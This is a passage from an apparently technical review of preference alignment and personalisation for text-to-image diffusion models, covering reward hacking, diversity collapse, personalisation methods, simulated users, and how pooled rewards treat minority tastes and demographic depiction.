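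The ParetoSlider paper's check on general quality has a similar weakness. The paper reports that quality stays nearly flat as the slider setting changes, but its table gives only averages over all settings, which could hide a drop at one of them. ParetoSlider averaged 0.568 on an aesthetic score and 0.254 on the CLIP score, below prompt rewriting's 0.594 and 0.278.

Even independent evaluators can miss the same defects. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (Hong, Kao and colleagues, 2026) tests evaluators on 202 pairs of images in which one image has a visible defect, such as a duplicated limb, and the other does not. HPS scored the image without the defect higher in 53% of pairs, the aesthetic predictor in 42% and ImageReward in 68%, where guessing would give 50%. A vision-language model given an instruction tuned for the task picked the correct image in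 80%.

The same researchers trained Janus-Pro, an image generator that is not a diffusion model, on HPS and an object detector together. This gave steadier gains than training on either reward alone, but the images still had oversaturated colours and distorted objects. Adding the defect detector as a third reward raised a separate realism score from 0.48 to 0.58 but lowered the aesthetic score from 0.60 to 0.52, so protecting against one kind of reward hacking can make another score worse.

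Human studies can catch problems that automated measures miss. In Serrano-Lozano and colleagues' tests, FlowSlider spread visual change almost as evenly as their own method, UniSlider, with an unevenness of 0.675 against 0.652. But on the two measures in their user study, people favoured FlowSlider only 14% and 27% of the time, compared with 83% on both for UniSlider. Golan and colleagues compared ParetoSlider with its rivals using only automated measures, so it is unclear whether people would rank them in the same order.

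### Loss of diversity

*Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) distinguishes two effects of over-optimisation. In semantic collapse, the content of the images becomes unrecognisable, and they score lower on reward models not used in training. In diversity collapse, the images become too similar, and the average distance between pairs of images falls.

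*Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured both effects in FLUX.1-dev after training on HPS v2.1 alone and on HPS v2.1 with CLIP. It used 3,200 prompts for particular faces, art styles, layouts and tones, and measured how varied the results were. DanceGRPO is a close relative of Flow-GRPO. Higher values are better in every column.

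| Training | HPS v2.1 | GenEval | Variety of art styles | Variety of tones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.310 | 0.663 | 0.179 | 0.408 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS | 0.367 | 0.517 | 0.044 | 0.168 |
| Flow-GRPO on HPS and CLIP | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.133 | 0.316 |
| DanceGRPO on HPS | 0.361 | 0.522 | 0.130 | 0.259 |
| DanceGRPO on HPS and CLIP | 0.333 | 0.581 | 0.108 | 0.344 |
| Chen and colleagues' method on HPS | 0.343 | 0.636 | 0.253 | 0.412 |

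Adding CLIP as a second reward with Flow-GRPO recovered most of the lost accuracy on GenEval and part of the lost variety. With DanceGRPO, adding CLIP restored some variety in tones, but the variety of styles fell further. CLIP may help partly by limiting how far HPS rises.

Chen and colleagues' method corrects the reward for HPS's bias towards smooth, glossy pictures. It matched the HPS and GenEval scores of Flow-GRPO trained on both rewards and produced nearly twice the variety of styles. Correcting a biased reward can therefore preserve more diversity than adding a second reward. *Beyond the Dirac Delta* (2026) reports that a KL penalty only partly prevented the loss of diversity when Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 3.5 Medium were trained on PickScore or HPS v2.

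These experiments used fixed rewards, but a model controlled by a slider could lose different amounts of diversity at different settings. Measuring diversity at each setting would show this, but high diversity at a middle setting is not always desirable, since a model that switches at random between photographs and sketches would also score high.

### What each approach costs

ParetoSlider takes 3.6 hours to train, plus warm-up, while training two single-reward models for as many epochs on the same hardware would take about 6.9 hours. ParetoSlider can become the slower option when a developer adds another reward later.

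In the table, $m$ is the number of rewards. The generation times are Cheng and colleagues' measurements for two rewards on Stable Diffusion 1.5.

| Approach | Training runs | Storage besides the original model | Generation cost | Adding a reward later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One conditioned model | 1 | One adapter and a small conditioning network | About the same as the original model | Train again on all rewards |
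| Averaged parameters | $m$ | $m$ adapters | Same as the original model (5.5 s) | One new run |
| Blended denoising steps | $m$ | $m$ adapters | $m$ network runs per step (11.1 s) | One new run |
| Blending with one random adapter per step | $m$ | $m$ adapters | One network run per step (5.6 s) | One new run |

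## How does a model learn what an individual user prefers?

Few people could say how much weight they want on HPS or the CLIP score, but most can point to the picture they like better. There are two main ways to learn a person's taste from such choices. One is to estimate the preference weights that best explain them. The other is to turn them into a user embedding, a vector that represents the person's taste and serves as an extra input to the generator.

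### Estimating preference weights from choices

Suppose a user's own reward is a weighted sum of known rewards $r_i$, with unknown weights $w_{u,i}$. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the probability that this user prefers image $x^+$ to image $x^-$:

$$P_u(x^+ \succ x^-) = \sigma\Big(\sum_i w_{u,i}\,\big[r_i(x^+) - r_i(x^-)\big]\Big)$$

Only the weights are unknown, so fitting them to a list of the user's choices is ordinary logistic regression. The fitted weights don't have to sum to one, and larger weights mean the user's choices are more predictable.

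*Personalize at Test Time* (Bai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) fitted reward weights to the choices of five artificial users, who judged images by a mixture of CLIP score, aesthetic score, HPS, PickScore and colourfulness. After 100 choices per user, the fitted weights predicted 89% to 91% of new choices, compared with 77% to 82% for the best single reward.

Recovering the weights themselves was harder. One artificial user had a weight of 0.26 on HPS and 0.20 on PickScore, but the fitted weights were 0.25 and 0.37. HPS and PickScore often give the same image the higher score, so different weights can explain the same choices. The error could matter more when a generator maximises the fitted reward, because strong optimisation can lead to images that the two rewards score differently.

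### What mixing known rewards cannot reach

HPS, PickScore, ImageReward and the aesthetic predictor are all trained on pooled judgments, so each score reflects what many people liked on average. Mixing the scores only gives a blend of these averages. If every reward scores one image above another, so does every mixture. Someone who likes grainy, muted photographs therefore cannot get them by changing the weights if every reward scores smooth, vivid ones higher.

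Allowing negative weights removes this restriction, but a negative weight on HPS rewards images for being less glossy and for anything else that lowers HPS, such as ignoring the prompt.

If two images have the same score on every reward, no choice of weights, positive or negative, can rank one above the other. Pooling annotators' choices can cause such ties. If half the annotators prefer muted colours and the other half prefer vivid ones, a reward model fitted to all their choices may not take colour into account, even though every annotator cares about it. A preference for muted colours then lies outside the span of the rewards, which is the set of all their weighted sums. Adding a direct measure of colourfulness as a reward would bring that preference into the span.

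Lee, Heo and Lee (2025), in *Personalized Reward Modeling for Text-to-Image Generation*, object to any fixed list of criteria because people attend to different things in the same picture. Their reward model, PIGReward, generates explanations for a few of a user's past choices and derives the user's criteria from those explanations. On rankings they collected from their own participants, five common rewards picked the preferred image only 36% to 52% of the time. But in the same comparison, PickScore scored 51% on Pick-a-Pic, while its developers had measured 70.5% on that dataset, so the design of the test probably explains part of the low scores.

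### Fifty dimensions instead of five

Bai and colleagues keep the weighted sum but widen its span. Their method, Personalize at Test Time (PAT), replaces the usual rewards with 50 narrower scores:

1. A vision-language model, which takes both images and text as input, labels 50,000 images with 512 visual attributes, such as art styles, colour palettes and moods.
2. An autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, reduces the 512 labels to 50 numbers.
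3. Another network learns to produce 50 scores for any image and prompt, using these numbers as a guide.
4. For each user, the method fits 50 weights to the choices on record.

Each user's weights are $w_u = G + b_u$, where $G$ is the same for everyone and $b_u$ is the user's personal deviation. A penalty on the size of $b_u$ keeps the weights close to $G$ for users who have made few choices.

Bai and colleagues tested PAT on the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices, holding out 50 pairs per user. PAT predicted about 77% of the held-out choices, compared with about 69% when all users shared the same weights. This gain suggests that Pick-a-Pic contains a useful amount of variation between users, although Lee and colleagues warn that it shows little distinct variation because its creators wanted to capture general preferences.

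The test may still overstate how well the method works. Bai and colleagues held out pairs rather than prompts, and Pick-a-Pic users often compare several images for the same prompt, so some test prompts may also appear in training. Also, 390 of the 631 users had more than 60 training pairs, far more than a new user would supply. But personal weights improved accuracy by at least 5.5 points in every group, including users with only 11 to 20 pairs.

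Weighted combinations of the 50 scores can also represent only a limited range of preferences, and training pushes each score to favour the images that people in general preferred. Updating the scores and the users' weights alternately lets the scores adapt to individual choices, which raised accuracy by about two and a half points.

PAT leaves Stable Diffusion 3.5 unchanged and adjusts the starting noise of each image to raise the user's reward. It makes 30 adjustments, each of which requires generating an image in 30 steps and backpropagating through all of them, so a picture takes many times longer than usual. GPT-5.5 judged which image better matched a profile of the user's taste, and chose PAT's over the ordinary model's 63.0% of the time. Average PickScore, HPS and CLIP scores barely changed, so a general improvement in quality probably doesn't explain the result.

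### An embedding from four choices

With a user embedding, nobody has to choose the dimensions of taste in advance. PPD used one-hot vectors for its three artificial users, but real people need a different kind of vector because a one-hot vector cannot represent someone new. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* runs four of the user's past choices, each with its prompt, preferred image and rejected image, through LLaVA-OneVision, a vision-language model. It uses a hidden state, a vector of numbers from inside the network, as the embedding. The generator learns to use these embeddings during training, so it can adapt to a new user from only four choices without further training.

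PPD tested whether its embeddings differ between people by training a classifier to identify which of 300 users an embedding came from. The right user was among the classifier's top 16 guesses 90% of the time, compared with 5% for random guessing. However, this doesn't show that the embeddings capture taste. Pick-a-Pic users write their own prompts, and the prompts are part of the input, so the classifier could recognise someone who always asks for anime characters even if the embedding contains nothing about which images they prefer.

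The developers compared PPD with its reference model, Stable Cascade, on one new prompt for each of 277 users seen in training and 192 unseen users. GPT-4o received the user's four choices and judged which of the two new images that user would prefer. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and the developers dropped pairs where its answers disagreed.

PPD won 83% of the comparisons for seen users, 78% for unseen users and 81% overall. The abstract gives an average win rate of 76% and doesn't explain the difference. With at most 192 unseen users, the standard error of their win rate is about three percentage points, so chance could explain both the gap between 76% and 78% and the gap between seen and unseen users.

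GPT-4o matched people's own choices 83% of the time. If GPT-4o's errors were random, no method could score above 83%, even if users always preferred its images. PPD reached this limit for seen users. Either GPT-4o was more accurate on these pairs than on the recorded choices, or it favored PPD's images regardless of the user.

A general improvement in image quality could plausibly explain PPD's win rates over Stable Cascade. Stable Cascade had no preference training in this comparison, and ordinary Diffusion-DPO on everyone's choices also improved its scores in the test with artificial users. For real users, the paper compares PPD with Diffusion-DPO only through example images. The win rates therefore support the claim that PPD improves on Stable Cascade in GPT-4o's judgment, but they don't show how much of the improvement comes from personalization. A better test would compare images made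 with the user's own embedding to those made with someone else's.

When Bai and colleagues reproduced PPD on Stable Diffusion 3.5, it beat the ordinary model only 58.5% of the time. They told their judge to ignore image quality, which fits the same explanation. But they also used a different base model and had less reason than PPD's developers to tune the method well.

### Asking people to explain their choices

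A user's choice between two pictures doesn't show why the user made it. Someone who rejects pixel art in cool colours may dislike the pixels or the colours. In *ViPer* (Salehi, Shafiei and colleagues, 2024), users explain their reasons by commenting on at least eight images, and a vision-language model turns the comments into lists of liked and disliked attributes.

ViPer needs no fine-tuning of the generator. It uses the generator's text encoder $E$, which turns words into vectors, to shift the prompt's vector towards the likes and away from the dislikes:

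$$\mathbf{p} = E(\text{prompt}) + \beta\,\big[E(\text{likes}) - E(\text{dislikes})\big]$$

It adjusts the noise predictions in the same direction. Users can set $\beta$ between 0 and 1 to control how personal the pictures are.

Twenty people tested ViPer on their own preferences. In one test, each person saw eight images for the same prompt, one made for them and seven without personalisation. They ranked their own image first 86.1% of the time, compared with 12.5% expected from guessing. In another test, the seven alternatives were images ViPer had made for other users, and people ranked their own first 65.4% of the time.

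The 65.4% figure is stronger evidence of personalisation than PPD's win rates, because all eight images had received the same kind of treatment and the users judged for themselves. The drop from 86.1% suggests that part of ViPer's advantage over the ordinary model is a general improvement, although Salehi and colleagues attribute the drop to similar tastes among the participants.

The method depends on users being able to describe what they like. Stable Diffusion's text encoder also accepts only 77 tokens, so some attributes can get lost.

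### Learning from simulated users

In *PrefGen*, Mo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used likes and dislikes without comments to train a vision-language model to predict whether a user would like an image. They then looked for the layers that hold information about taste. Middle layers were best for telling users apart, identifying the right one of 300 about 19 times as often as chance. The top four layers were best for separating images a user liked from those the same user disliked.

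PrefGen feeds Stable Diffusion XL one embedding from each of these two sources, plus a CLIP embedding of one image the user liked. Most of its training data came from about 50,000 users simulated by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each with an assigned list of likes and dislikes.

The researchers then replaced one embedding at a time with another user's and measured how closely the generated image matched the style of the original user's liked images. Replacing the liked-image embedding lowered this score from 59.2 to 53.3, but replacing either of the other two left it at 58.3 or above, so much of the personal fit seems to come from a single reference picture. The other two embeddings still help a lot, since a baseline without them scored only 45.0, but they apparently help almost as much when they belong to someone else.

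Fifteen experts chose PrefGen's images over each rival's more than 63% of the time. But they were judging which image better matched pictures a stranger had liked, so the comparison tested style matching as much as taste.

### Building a new user from known ones

*Premier* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) learns user embeddings directly instead of taking them from a vision-language model. It trains an embedding for each of 1,000 users chosen from PrefGen's mostly simulated data, together with an adapter that connects the embedding to FLUX.1-dev. Training uses the ordinary flow-matching loss on images the users liked, without rejected ones. A second loss encourages different users' embeddings to affect the generator differently. Without it, the model learned mostly a generic taste.

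A new user supplies eight liked images. Training a fresh embedding of about 30,000 numbers on so few images risks overfitting, so Premier writes it as a linear combination of the known users' embeddings:

$$e_{\text{new}} = \sum_{n=1}^{1000} a_n\, e_n$$

Only the coefficients $a_n$ change, and fitting them takes 30 minutes on one GPU. With fewer than eight images, this worked better than training the embedding directly, but direct training scored higher when there were more images.

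Wang and colleagues measured personal fit with ViPer's scoring model, which estimates how much a user would like an image from examples of their likes and dislikes. Premier scored 0.69, ViPer 0.52 and FLUX.1-dev without personalisation 0.40. The comparison is unfair to ViPer because it worked from automatic captions of the liked images instead of the written comments it was designed for. A separate LoRA adapter for each user scored slightly higher than Premier, at 0.71, but followed the prompts less well and needed 10.7 MB per user, compared with 61 KB for Premier.

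The table compares the five methods. Each result comes from a different test, so the numbers do not rank them.

| Method | What a new user provides | Extra work for a new user | Who judged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPD | 4 pairs | One run of a vision-language model | GPT-4o | Beat Stable Cascade 78% of the time (unseen users) |
| ViPer | Comments on 8 or more images | Extracting likes and dislikes | The users themselves | Own image ranked first among eight users' images 65.4% of the time |
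| PrefGen | A few liked and disliked images | One run of a vision-language model | 15 experts | Beat each rival more than 63% of the time |
| Premier | 8 liked images | 30 minutes of training | ViPer's scoring model | 0.69, against 0.40 without personalisation |
| PAT | 11 or more pairs | Fitting 50 weights, then slow generation | GPT-5.5 | Beat Stable Diffusion 3.5 63.0% of the time |

### Points between two users

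If each user is represented by a vector, we can average two users' vectors. When the vectors are fitted reward weights, this also averages the users' rewards, and the best model for the averaged reward is the geometric mixture of their two ideal models. This mixture favours pictures that both users like, if there are any, so it could suit a couple choosing a poster.

The midpoint of two hidden states from a vision-language model might not correspond to any set of choices a real person could make, and the generator has not been trained on it. *Personalized Preference Fine-tuning of Diffusion Models* states that real users' embeddings "exhibit a linear correlation", but its interpolation examples use only the artificial users.

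Premier gives some support for combining users, since its combinations produce images that suit people outside the training set. But it searches for the coefficients that best reproduce the eight liked images and doesn't require those coefficients to be positive or to sum to one, so the new user may lie far outside the region between the known ones. The results show that the space contains useful points, but not that a midpoint between two users represents a mixture of their tastes.

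Premier also has a milder form of the span limit, because it can only combine tastes it has already seen. With 100 training users instead of 1,000, its score fell from 0.70 to 0.50, though part of that drop may come from the adapter having less training data.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (Maerten, Verwiebe and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that predicts each person's image ratings. It was trained on about 70,000 ratings of 5,077 images from around 200 people, with about 15 ratings per image. For a new user, the method finds the known users whose highly rated images look most similar to the new user's, then averages their embeddings, giving the closest matches the most weight. The new user's embedding therefore always lies between those of known users.

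For unseen users, this model correctly predicted which of two images a person rated higher in 66.3% of cases, compared with 64.3% for HPSv3, which gives an image the same score for every user. Some of the two-point gain may come from training on the same kind of images and ratings as in the test. Averaging like-minded neighbours therefore seems safe, but the benefit is small, and this result is little evidence about the midpoint between people with opposite tastes. To test that midpoint, both users would have to compare images made from it with images made from their own embeddings. Neither PPD nor Premier reports such a test.

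### Simulated users in place of real ones

Much of the evidence for these methods comes from AI models that simulate users. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured how well such simulation works for language models. They invited back 530 people who had rated chatbot responses two years earlier. Each person talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. The researchers then repeated the experiment with GPT-4o simulating each person, based on their demographics and their own descriptions of their values and preferences.

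The simulated users predicted the overall result well. Chatbot strengths estimated from the simulated users' rankings had a correlation of 0.98 to 0.99 with those estimated from the real rankings. The simulated users were much worse at predicting individuals. GPT-4o picked a person's favourite chatbot 40% of the time when it ranked that person's actual conversations and 32% of the time when it held its own conversations, compared with 25% for guessing. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time, which is a more realistic ceiling than 100%.

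The order in which the chatbots were listed also strongly affected GPT-4o's rankings. When it held its own conversations, it ranked the first chatbot listed as the best 45% of the time and the last only 7%. Real participants only slightly preferred the chatbot listed last. PPD guarded against this bias by judging each pair in both orders.

These error rates may not apply to images. GPT-4o had examples of the user's choices in the PPD test but not in Kirk and colleagues' experiment, and PAT used a newer judge. The pattern still warrants caution, because a judge that correctly identifies which model people prefer on average can often be wrong about a particular person.

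Simulated users may also make poor training data. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, simulated users' conversations were much more alike than real people's. In ViPer, by contrast, Salehi and colleagues gave each simulated user a random list of about 50 attributes and required any two lists to differ greatly, so these users are probably easier to tell apart than real ones, whose tastes overlap.

Ratings from the real participants show that the gain from personalisation can be small. On a 100-point scale, a chatbot fine-tuned on everyone's pooled preferences scored 4.3 points above the original, and one with a learned embedding for each user scored 5.8 points above the original. About three quarters of the gain therefore came without any personalisation. When GPT-4o ranked the real conversations, it wrongly placed the pooled chatbot above the personalised one.

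## What happens to minority tastes when a model is trained on everyone's choices?

Reward models such as PickScore and HPS pool many people's choices into a single ranking, the population-level preference. Suppose 70% of people prefer image A to image B, and the other 30% prefer B. The Bradley-Terry formula fits these choices when A's reward exceeds B's by

$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3}\approx 0.85$$

Fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of A over B by $\exp(0.85/\alpha)$. The table shows the result if the reference model is equally likely to produce either image:

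| KL strength α | Share of A | Chance of at least one B among four images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 76% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 49% |
| 0.2 | 98.6% | 6% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.1% |

At $\alpha = 1$, the model reproduces the population's split between A and B, but at $\alpha = 0.2$, nearly everyone gets A, including the people who prefer B. The model can't treat the two groups differently because its input doesn't identify the user.

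Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) analyse this effect in language models in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. They point out that even $\alpha = 1$ reproduces the split only if the reference model favours neither option. If it already produces A 90% of the time, fine-tuning at $\alpha = 1$ raises that to 95%. Their remedy replaces the KL penalty with a bonus for varied output, so that the ideal model matches the split implied by the reward. In practice, the match was only partial. On Llama-2-7B, the divergence between the model's preferences and the reward model's fell from 2.23 to 1.57. The method also needs the probability of each finished output, which is impractical to compute for a diffusion model.

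If 70% of people prefer A and 30% prefer B, a model that matches this split gives people who prefer B their favourite only 30% of the time. When each person gets one image, the model gives people their favourite 58% of the time overall ($0.7^2 + 0.3^2$), compared with 70% for a model that always produces A. The varied model is fairer to people who prefer B, but it disappoints more people overall. Its advantage is clearer when users generate several images and pick one. A model that takes a user embedding could avoid this trade-off by giving each person their own favourite.

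### Pooled choices as an election

With more than two images, the pooled reward doesn't always follow the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove that it ranks images by their Borda count, a rule from voting theory. An image's Borda count is the share of people who prefer it to another image, averaged over all the other images. They assume unlimited data, comparisons spread evenly over all pairs, and a reward model flexible enough to give each image any score.

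Suppose 60% of people rank three images A, B, C from best to worst, and 40% rank them B, C, A:

| Image | Preferred to A by | Preferred to B by | Preferred to C by | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Most people like A best, but B has the highest count. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these choices gives B a score about 0.31 higher than A's, so fine-tuning from equal odds at $\alpha = 0.2$ produces B 82% of the time. If the developers had left C out of the comparisons, the model would have produced A 88% of the time. The outcome therefore depends on which images the developers include, and the model can favor an image that few people dislike over the one most people like best.

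Borda counts also give people a reason to misreport their preferences. If the 60% group falsely ranks B last, B's count falls to 40%, C's rises to 50%, and A wins with 60%.

Training on everyone's choices also barely accounts for how strongly people feel. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an aid programme for low-income students. Training on all customers' choices makes the chatbot mention the grant less, which spares the majority a small inconvenience but greatly harms the minority. Fitting the reward differently would not solve this, because comparisons alone do not always contain enough information to recover the average benefit. Giving less weight to strong feelings can also be useful, since it limits the influence of a small group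 with extreme demands.

Pooling works much better when people disagree only by mistake. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the random errors follow the same distribution for every image, the pooled reward generally ranks images by their average value to people. Whether pooling harms anyone therefore depends on how much of the disagreement comes from taste rather than error.

### The case for suppressing minority labels

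*When Preferences Diverge* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that minority labels damage training, whatever their cause. Some are errors by lazy or confused annotators. For a Pick-a-Pic prompt about the Titanic sinking into a glass of water, the annotator chose an image that the researchers considered clearly worse and a poorer match for the prompt. Other minority labels reflect taste. When the researchers asked 25 people to compare two images for a prompt about a girl who used to be a cat, 18 preferred one image and 7 preferred the other, which was the one the dataset labelled as better.

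To measure the damage, the researchers reversed a random share of the labels in Pick-a-Pic and fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives the average ImageReward score for ordinary Diffusion-DPO and for their own method, Adaptive-DPO:

| Labels reversed | Diffusion-DPO | Adaptive-DPO |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.16 | 0.43 |
| 10% | 0.05 | 0.39 |
| 20% | 0.00 | 0.34 |
| 30% | −0.05 | 0.31 |

The original model scored −0.15, so reversing 20% of the labels removed about half of Diffusion-DPO's gain. On Stable Diffusion XL, the same change lowered the score from 0.87 to 0.70.

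Adaptive-DPO gives less weight to pairs whose labels look unusual. It compares $M$ snapshots of the model, made up of the current version and running averages of earlier ones. Let $\ell_m$ measure how much more snapshot $m$ favours the labelled winner than the reference model does. The method computes

$$c = 1 - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\sigma(\rho\,\ell_m), \qquad s = \mathrm{Var}(\ell_1,\dots,\ell_M), \qquad W = \frac{1}{1 + k\,s\,c}$$

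The constant $\rho$ sets the scale, and $W$ multiplies the pair's loss. The factor $c$ is close to 1 when the snapshots favour the labelled loser, and $s$ is large when they differ from one another. With $k = 10$, the setting for Stable Diffusion 1.5, a pair with $sc = 0.01$ keeps 91% of its weight, while one with $sc = 0.5$ keeps 17%. The method also sets a larger target margin for pairs that look like majority choices, but leaving this out lowered ImageReward only from 0.43 to 0.41.

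Zhang and colleagues call $c$ "intra-annotator confidence" and $s$ "inter-annotator stability", but both depend on the model's own judgments and use no information about the annotators. Those judgments mostly follow the majority because networks tend to learn the most common patterns first. A label therefore loses influence when it conflicts with what the model has learned from everyone else, and the rule can't distinguish a careless annotator from one with unusual taste. The rule can also miss obvious mistakes, because if a label conflicts with every snapshot by the same amount, $s$ is zero and the pair keeps its full weight.

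The experiment with reversed labels imitates labeling errors well but minority tastes poorly. Reversing 20% of labels at random turns a 70% majority into a 62% majority. The reward gap shrinks from 0.85 to 0.49, but the image the majority prefers still has the higher reward. Since this happens to every pair, the effect resembles training with a larger $\alpha$. Real tastes are not random in this way, because someone who dislikes glossy images will reject them repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that real minority labels probably follow a different distribution, which is why they also trained on the unaltered dataset.

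The result on unaltered data, 0.43 against 0.16, doesn't settle the question either. The evaluation used ImageReward, PickScore, HPS and the aesthetic predictor, which all measure what people liked on average. A method that discounts minority choices should do well on these scores whether or not those choices were mistakes. Some of the gain may also come from better training in general, since fine-tuning on only the preferred images scored 0.31, almost twice Diffusion-DPO's score. The researchers did not test whether people with minority tastes liked the results.

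*Pref-GRPO* (2025) also treats disagreement as random. It tests its training method by reversing each comparison with 10% probability, which it describes as roughly the typical rate of human disagreement on images. Two annotators who each made random errors at that rate would agree 82% of the time. Wu and colleagues' annotators agreed only 65.2% of the time on images from two similar generators, so people disagree on close comparisons far more than this test assumes.

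### Asking for an ugly picture

A pooled reward can also override what a user explicitly requests. Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position: Universal Aesthetic Alignment Narrows Artistic Expression* that artists often use blur, clashing colours or harsh lighting on purpose. They had a vision-language model rewrite 300 ordinary image captions to request two to four features that annotators usually mark down. Image generators then produced one picture from each original caption and one from its rewritten version.

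The researchers gave reward models the rewritten prompt and both pictures, and checked which picture each model scored higher. The same vision-language model supplied the correct answers, and its judgments agreed closely with human raters' (a kappa of 0.80, where 1 is perfect agreement).

| Model | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5% |
| CLIP | 91.3% |
| PickScore | 85.1% |
| HPS | 83.5% |
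| ImageReward | 76.2% |
| HPS v2.1 | 56.5% |
| HPSv3 | 38.1% |

BLIP and CLIP, which were trained only to match images with text, did best, so the prompts were not too difficult to understand. HPSv3 did worse than guessing. PickScore and the first HPS did much better than the later versions of HPS, perhaps because they were trained on the choices of people picking images for their own prompts. The models differ in other ways too, but their results show that training on preferences doesn't have to produce a strong bias against ugly pictures.

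HPSv3's developers removed much of the disagreement before training. According to Guo and colleagues, annotators had to reach 80% agreement with professional artists, and training used only pairs with more than 95% confidence in the annotators' agreement. The first requirement would often exclude people with unusual tastes, and the second would exclude divisive images.

Generators trained on such rewards showed a similar bias. DanceFlux is a version of Flux trained on HPS v2.1 and the CLIP score. In about 64% of cases, its picture for the rewritten prompt fit that prompt no better than its picture for the original caption did. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own team's taste instead of an average, followed the rewritten prompts best among the Flux models. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on PickScore made its "ugly" pictures prettier but did not significantly reduce how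 often they fit the prompt better than the ordinary ones.

The results for emotions were similar. The researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, fearful or sad. When the prompt described the negative emotion, HPSv3 scored the matching face higher in only 19% of cases for anger, 32% for fear and 44% for sadness. BLIP did so in 96%, 79% and 95% of cases. DanceFlux's angry faces scored 0.27 on a measure of how well they showed the emotion, compared with 0.51 for faces from the Flux model it started from. Its happy faces scored higher than that model's, at 0.61 compared with 0.50.

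The bias also affects real art. Guo and colleagues collected 2,928 photographs with deliberate blur, grain or extreme exposure, and generated a clean picture of the same content for each. Even when the prompt described the photograph's style, HPSv3 scored the clean picture 5.9 points higher on average, and its scores mostly fall between 0 and 15. About 10,000 paintings averaged 5.86, which is lower than the averages of most image generators on HPSv3's leaderboard. Some of these gaps may reflect other differences between generated images and photographs or paintings.

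These tests measure whether models follow explicit requests. A language model wrote the requests by combining flaws at random, so real artists might ask for something quite different. The tests also don't directly measure how well models serve users who have an unusual taste but don't describe it. Those users are probably worse off, since a model that doesn't follow written requests is unlikely to satisfy a preference the user never stated.

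One objection is that a model should produce attractive pictures by default because most people want them. Guo and colleagues accept this default as long as users can override it. Google's Nano Banana shows that a model can offer both the default and the override. Its HPSv3 score fell by 9.4 points when it was prompted for an ugly picture, while DanceFlux's fell by only 1.1.

### Who appears in the pictures

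Rewards can also change which people a model depicts. Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues tested this in *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) with three generators that produce an image in one step. For neutral prompts such as "photo of a doctor", they searched for starting noise that gave a person of a particular race and gender. They then adjusted the noise over 100 rounds to raise a reward and checked whether the person's apparent race or gender had changed.

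Raising HPS turned 89% of the non-White people into people classified as White, compared with 76% for ImageReward and 36% for the CLIP score. People who started out as White mostly stayed White. ImageReward also turned more than 39% of the women into men. Unusual, easily disturbed starting noise could explain part of this. But lowering the rewards left most non-White people non-White, so the direction of the reward matters.

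In a separate test, the prompts specified a person's gender and an everyday activity, such as eating a pizza or riding a bike. Raising PickScore increased the share of images flagged as sexual by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men.

The researchers also scored sets of images that showed similar people of different races and genders. HPS and ImageReward tended to rank images of White people highest, even when the prompt used a negative word such as "dishonest". Images of men scored higher for jobs that employment statistics show are mostly held by men, and likewise for women. The reward models thus seem to favour what is common or familiar as well as what is well made.

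This is weaker evidence about fine-tuning than about the reward models. Abdel Magid and colleagues changed only the starting noise, without a KL penalty towards a reference model, and fine-tuning might cause smaller or larger shifts. They classified race and gender by comparing CLIP's image features with those of photographs of real people, so errors in CLIP could affect the results, especially for rewards built on CLIP. The study also doesn't show how much of the bias came from people's choices. The CLIP score, which isn't trained on preferences, caused a smaller shift in the same direction, so some of the bias probably comes from captioned images on the web.

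### Telling noise from taste

The earlier 70/30 split could come from two different populations. In one, 70% of people always prefer A and 30% always prefer B. In the other, everyone slightly prefers A but picks B 30% of the time by mistake or on a whim. Two people chosen at random agree 58% of the time in both populations, and the pooled reward is the same. Asking each person twice would tell the populations apart, because people with fixed tastes always repeat their answer, while people in the other population repeat it only 58% of the time.

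Leder, Goller and colleagues (2016), in *Private and Shared Taste in Art and Face Appreciation*, used repeated ratings in this way. Women in Vienna rated 100 abstract artworks and 100 male faces, then rated them all again a week later. The table shows how much of the variation in ratings each source explained among those who rated by their own taste:

| Source of variation | Abstract art | Faces |
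|---|---|---|
| Shared taste (some pictures are more popular) | 15.9% | 44.7% |
| Private taste (a person likes particular pictures) | 46.5% | 25.7% |
| Some people give higher ratings overall | 13.2% | 9.9% |
| Error | 22.6% | 18.2% |

If each person had rated each picture only once, private taste and error would be impossible to separate. For abstract art, private taste made up two thirds of the two combined. The share could be different for generated images, and the participants were mostly psychology students. But the result shows that treating all disagreement as noise can be misleading. It also suggests that the right way to treat disagreement depends on what the pictures show, since people agreed much more about faces than about abstract art.

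People also can't be expected to agree with each other more than they agree with their own earlier answers. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* found that people's ratings of how dominant a face looked correlated at 0.62 with their own earlier ratings, but only 0.37 with other people's. For ratings of gender, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.79, so differences in personal opinion could only have been small.

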